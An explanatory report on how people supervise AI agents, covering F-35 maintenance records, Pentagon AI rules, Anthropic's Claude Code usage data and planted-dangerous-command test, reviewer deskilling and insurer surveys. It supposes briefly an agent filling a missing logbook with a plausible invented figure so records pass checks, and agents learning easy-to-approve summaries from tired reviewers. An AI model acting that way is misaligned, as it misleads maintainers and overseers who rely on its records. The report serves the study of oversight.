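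An organisation that uses AI agents could make the same mistake. If a supply agency counts only on-time orders, its AI agent will look accurate even when buyers are quietly correcting its errors. The agency has to record each correction as an error by the agent and use those records to fix the cause.

An agent might have helped with ALIS by searching other systems for missing logbooks, which was part of the reassigned staff's work. It could also have made the problem worse by filling a gap with a plausible number of flying hours. The record would then pass the completeness check, ALIS would raise no alert, and the maintainer would lose the warning that a missing record provides.

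### What ODIN has changed

In January 2020, the Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), starting with the hardware. A squadron in Arizona moved to the new hardware that September but still ran ALIS software on it, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Team Edwards helps pave way for new F-35 ODIN hardware* (2020). Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reports that the first new software was delayed until 2025.

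The new equipment comes in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, compared with more than 800 pounds for some of the old servers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026). ALIS software runs about twice as fast on it. A $47.6 million order announced in February pays for further work on the transition, due by the end of December.

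In *F-35 Lightning II*, its review of fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) recommended fixing security flaws in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN. Pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. ALIS cannot record these restarts automatically, and pilots have historically under-reported them after landing, so the aircraft looks more reliable than it is. The test office wants ODIN to record them.

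The Pentagon has also started to measure the system's performance, as GAO recommended in 2014. According to the status page for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the department showed in April 2026 that it had set targets for ODIN, such as how quickly staff can complete certain maintenance tasks, and had a way to track ODIN's effect on the fleet. The page does not give the results or the share of parts that now arrive without a logbook.

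Parts inventory records, which are separate from the logbooks that grounded aircraft, are still poor. In June 2026, GAO reported that the department could not fully account for its F-35 spare parts and had no records showing how many it had bought or where they all were. An agent that relied on these inventory records could order parts the military already owns, or allocate a squadron a part that nobody can find.

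Allied air forces face some of the same risks because they draw on most of the same sources of F-35 spare parts and repairs. The partner countries include the United Kingdom, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark, Canada and Australia. A forecast that is too low for the US fleet can leave an allied squadron short as well. A reviewer at an American base sees that base's request but may not see the request it delays in Norway. Reform is also slower in a shared programme. Nearly 100 rules govern how the partners divide costs, and any departure from one requires the consent of every partner it affects.

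### Rules for supply software

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapon systems. It is meant to ensure that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and does not govern software that orders pumps or screens suppliers.

Supply software comes under more general rules. Under the Defense Department's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, staff are responsible for exercising judgement and care, and it should be possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Roberts writes that the Defense Logistics Agency has a central process for checking its AI projects against these principles. They do not specify which supply decisions need a person's approval or how much time the person should have.

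Some existing supply rules are more precise, although they were not written for AI. The requirement that commanders personally review the most urgent orders specifies both the decision and the person. The F-35 instruction on logbooks was just as clear, but two bases set it aside when it kept aircraft on the ground. One commander told GAO that he generally made maintainers resolve data problems before a flight, but that in wartime his squadron would fly without complete records and accept the risk. Units will face the same pressure to set aside rules on AI agents, so those rules need to state who may suspend a human check in an emergency and when the check resumes.

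The White House budget office issued guidance on buying AI in April 2025 and wants federal agencies to share what they learn from their purchases. A year later, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Defense Department, were not yet collecting those lessons systematically. One base may therefore buy a vendor's agent without knowing that another base has found that it misreads part numbers.

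### Reviewers' accuracy

The audits and agency accounts do not measure how accurately people review software's supply decisions. They report hours worked, requests sent and aircraft grounded, but not the share of errors that reviewers caught or the number of sound decisions that staff wrongly reversed. The experiment with West Point cadets does not provide these figures either, because it did not involve supply decisions.

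Reviewers are easier to evaluate in logistics than in insurance or lending in one respect, because demand often becomes known whatever the reviewer decides. A fair test has to compare the costs of errors as well as their size. Suppose an agent forecasts that units will need 100 pumps, a planner raises the figure to 150, and the units request 120. The planner's forecast is off by 30 pumps and the agent's by 20. But if a surplus pump costs $500 to store and a missing one costs $5,000 in lost use of a truck, the planner's error costs $15,000 and the agent's would have cost $100,000.

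Even recorded demand can understate what units need, because they may stop requesting a part they know is out of stock, or take one from another broken truck. The agent's low forecast will then look correct. To test how well its staff check orders, the Defense Logistics Agency could deliberately insert wrong quantities and part numbers alongside the errors they already fix each day, and stop any they miss before a supplier receives them. It could publish the share that staff caught without revealing how many pumps the military has.

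## Usage data and surveys from organisations that run agents

The military publishes little about how its staff supervise agents, but a company that sells an agent can record every approval and interruption. Anthropic has published the most data of this kind, mostly about Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer.

### How users supervise Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

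More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can detect some of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found instead that users interrupted more often (3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (3.0 to 3.2 percent).

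### Selective supervision or lost attention

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise more selectively, watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step. Many of them may instead have stopped checking, and may interrupt mainly for other reasons.

Interruptions are weak evidence that users are checking the agent's work. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 percent of interruptions, while 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If the 32 percent share also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or added context in about 3 percent of turns. New users can also refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, but users on automatic approval can't, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals.

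The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent less may have stopped using it long before then. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

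A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives the selective reading more support. It analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. When Anthropic's classifier rated a user an expert in the task, each prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also ended in verified success more than twice as often as novices'. People who know a subject thus seem able to delegate more without getting worse results. However, passing tests or the user's own confirmation could count as verification, so a session could be rated a success despite an unnoticed error.

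In *SWE-chat*, users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46 percent of prompts, even when they left all the coding to it. Yet this fully delegated work introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of collaborative work. Frequent objections therefore don't show that users catch the most important errors.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested users' attention more directly before it replaced manual approval with an automated check as Claude Code's default for most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in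 a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This decline fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Careless testers may have clicked through more requests and reached 50 sooner. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

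The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed only six that the testers refused, so adding their judgement would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the check was at least as safe as manual approval, and the announcement does not include the number of harmless commands the check blocked.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of its plans. They may save their attention for plans, or they may reject sound plans because they prefer another approach. Approval rates can't show which explanation is right, since most commands deserve approval. Responses to the planted commands are better evidence that people stop reading individual requests, because all of those commands deserved refusal. Users may still supervise by concentrating on plans and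 results, but they can't be relied on to stop a dangerous step.

### From code to claims and payments

Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply outside software. People can test and compare an agent's code before releasing it, but in medicine or finance, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it. A clinician who approves the wrongful refusal of a claim may also never hear about the patient again, whereas faulty code often fails when a developer runs it.

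Developers also choose their tasks, decide how closely to watch the agent and face some of the consequences if it fails. A claims reviewer gets her cases from a manager, and the patient suffers if a claim is wrongly refused. She may take more care than a paid tester because a patient could be harmed, or less because she has a quota.

Nearly half of the customer agents' actions in Anthropic's data were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 73 percent had some human involvement, but its classifier sometimes detected involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67 percent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest ones. An escalation rule should send difficult claims to people, but an insurer that followed this pattern would leave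 more of them to the agent.

### How overseeing agents may weaken reviewers

In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the harm to reviewers can outlast a single session. They reason that agents take over the work through which people practise judgement, so the people supervising the agents become less able to recognise mistakes.

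Mitchell and colleagues base their discussion of approval fatigue largely on accounts by developers and AI companies. One developer called the approval process "stultifying". Anthropic's experiment, published the same month, is stronger evidence because the correct answer was known. Fatigue may be temporary, in which case a break or fewer requests could restore a reviewer's attention.

Their evidence on loss of skill includes studies that link extended AI use to weaker critical thinking. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but this may reflect less effort while they have help rather than a loss of ability.

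Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it has already changed. Losing it is a separate problem from losing skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. A bank analyst might still know how to investigate a transfer, but not which accounts the agent had frozen while she was busy with another case. A better display could help with that, but it would not restore a skill she had stopped practising.

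The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. Those summaries would make careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

### Endoscopists after AI

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was a predictive model, not an agent. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

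Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have examined each patient less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

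The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, also below the earlier rate without it. The gap could be due to chance, but one would expect it if workload or patients had changed, because such a change would affect both groups. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work either with AI regularly or without it, then test both groups without AI.

Even if the skill loss was real, the study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. But a doctor who can't find an adenoma herself is unlikely to notice that the software missed it. A claims clinician who always starts from an agent's summary could similarly get out of practice at finding the important facts in a medical record.

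### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working conditions. Developers could make reviewers record their own view first, or have the software ask them at important moments, "What evidence would change your mind?" They could also group related actions for reviewers to judge together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. If a reviewer missed a planted error, her employer could give her a break or more training.

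Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and staff may learn to satisfy the measure without checking more carefully. Regular practice without AI may take less time away from claims work than it seems. If the invented insurer's ten physicians each spent half a day a week deciding claims without the agent, they would use a tenth of their time but still be deciding claims. The paper does not test whether its remedies work for people who supervise agents.

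One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people assess a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. This reply is plausible but relies partly on self-reports, and the endoscopy study is too short to show whether people adapt over several years.

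Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these can help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read them and that a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI to be that reliable, and that training on human preferences can reward agents for pleasing inattentive reviewers.

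Anthropic's experiment also suggests the objection that an automated check may do the job better than a person. The paper treats automated checks as a supplement to human review, but humans contributed very little in that experiment. The case for replacing people is weaker in claims review, where someone may need to phone a doctor and the law often allows only a clinician to refuse a claim.

### The insurance regulators' survey

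Sixteen US states surveyed large health insurers through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), with answers due in January 2025. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 84 percent of the 93 companies used AI or machine learning. The states had the authority to require answers, so the results do not come only from companies keen to discuss AI. The states also agreed not to use the answers to judge whether insurers complied with the law.

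NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024) asked companies to answer yes or no on whether they currently used AI or machine learning "as defined for this survey". That definition included generalised linear models, a standard statistical method much older than today's AI, so the 84 percent figure doesn't measure how many insurers use AI agents.

The report's summary also states that 12 percent of companies used AI to deny prior authorizations. This appears to overstate actual use, because NAIC's category for these answers includes companies that were only planning or exploring such use. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) lists nine of the 76 companies that sold individual insurance (12 percent) for denials and 52 (68 percent) for approvals. The survey may also be the source of the 8 to 12 percent range that the National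 Health Law Program cites for AI-supported refusals.

Fifty-nine companies said they audited their AI models, and 25 said they did not. Insurers also reported building human oversight into AI-driven decisions, according to an NAIC press release. Neither answer shows how often their reviewers correct an error.

### KPMG's quarterly surveys

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveys US business leaders every quarter. In September 2026, it reported that 49 percent of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios "where autonomous AI decision-making is prohibited". The others may have no such limits, or may not let AI make decisions at all.

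The table compares this result with KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), its banking survey for the same quarter and its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026).

| Practice | All industries, Q1 | All industries, Q2 | All industries, Q3 | Banks, Q1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bars autonomous decisions in high-risk cases | 43% | – | 49% | 67% |
| A person validates outputs but does not oversee each action | 57% | 52% | – | 76% |

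The second-quarter survey covered 204 leaders of organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. If the other samples were similar in size, chance alone could explain the rise from 43 to 49 percent. The wording of the question also changed. The first-quarter question was about how companies would manage agent risk over the next 6 to 12 months, so some answers may describe plans rather than current practice.

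KPMG calls the practice in the second row "human-in-the-loop", a term that usually means a person approves each action before the agent takes it. But a person who validates outputs without overseeing each action might see a claim only after the agent has paid it. On another page, KPMG reports that 63 percent of organisations required human validation of agents' outputs, compared with 57 percent in the table.

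Leaders' confidence in their ability to manage AI risks rose from 57 to 73 percent between the second and third quarters, but in the second quarter 43 percent named human oversight skills as a major challenge in deploying agents. The figure for banks was 41 percent in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q2 2026* (2026), which drew on 100 leaders, according to KPMG's press release. *Banking insights* (2026), from Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, found that only 18 percent of banks were "fully confident" in their AI governance and controls. Part of the gap may be because "fully confident" is a higher bar.

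### Reviewers' own accounts

In KPMG's surveys of executives, the share who said employees resisted agents because of extra workload or complexity rose from 28 to 51 percent in one quarter. In Fortune (2025), KPMG's Rahsaan Shears described "cognitive fatigue" among people working with AI. Both are second-hand accounts of what employees experience, and KPMG did not survey reviewers themselves.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who work with agents themselves, and conducted 53 interviews. It found that AI was radically changing software developers' work and causing both hope and concern. But these employees work for the company that makes the agent, and their experience may differ greatly from that of a clinician who reviews an insurer's claims all day.

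### Policy and performance

Suppose two insurers each send reviewers 1,000 claims containing 120 errors. Reviewers at one insurer correct 84 of the errors (70 percent), while those at the other do no better than Anthropic's testers and correct about 16. Both insurers could truthfully tell KPMG that a person validates the agent's outputs.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is only a formality, an agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. Like IMDA, the paper recommends tracking review times and overrides. It also recommends checking a sample of reviews and planting errors that the system blocks before they take effect.

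For agents that act alone until they need help, the paper recommends measuring both how quickly a person responds and how long they take to gain competent control. An analyst might open an alert within a minute but need another 20 to understand what the agent has done. A survey about company policy would not measure that delay. State insurance regulators have the authority to require answers, so they could ask for these measurements in their next survey.
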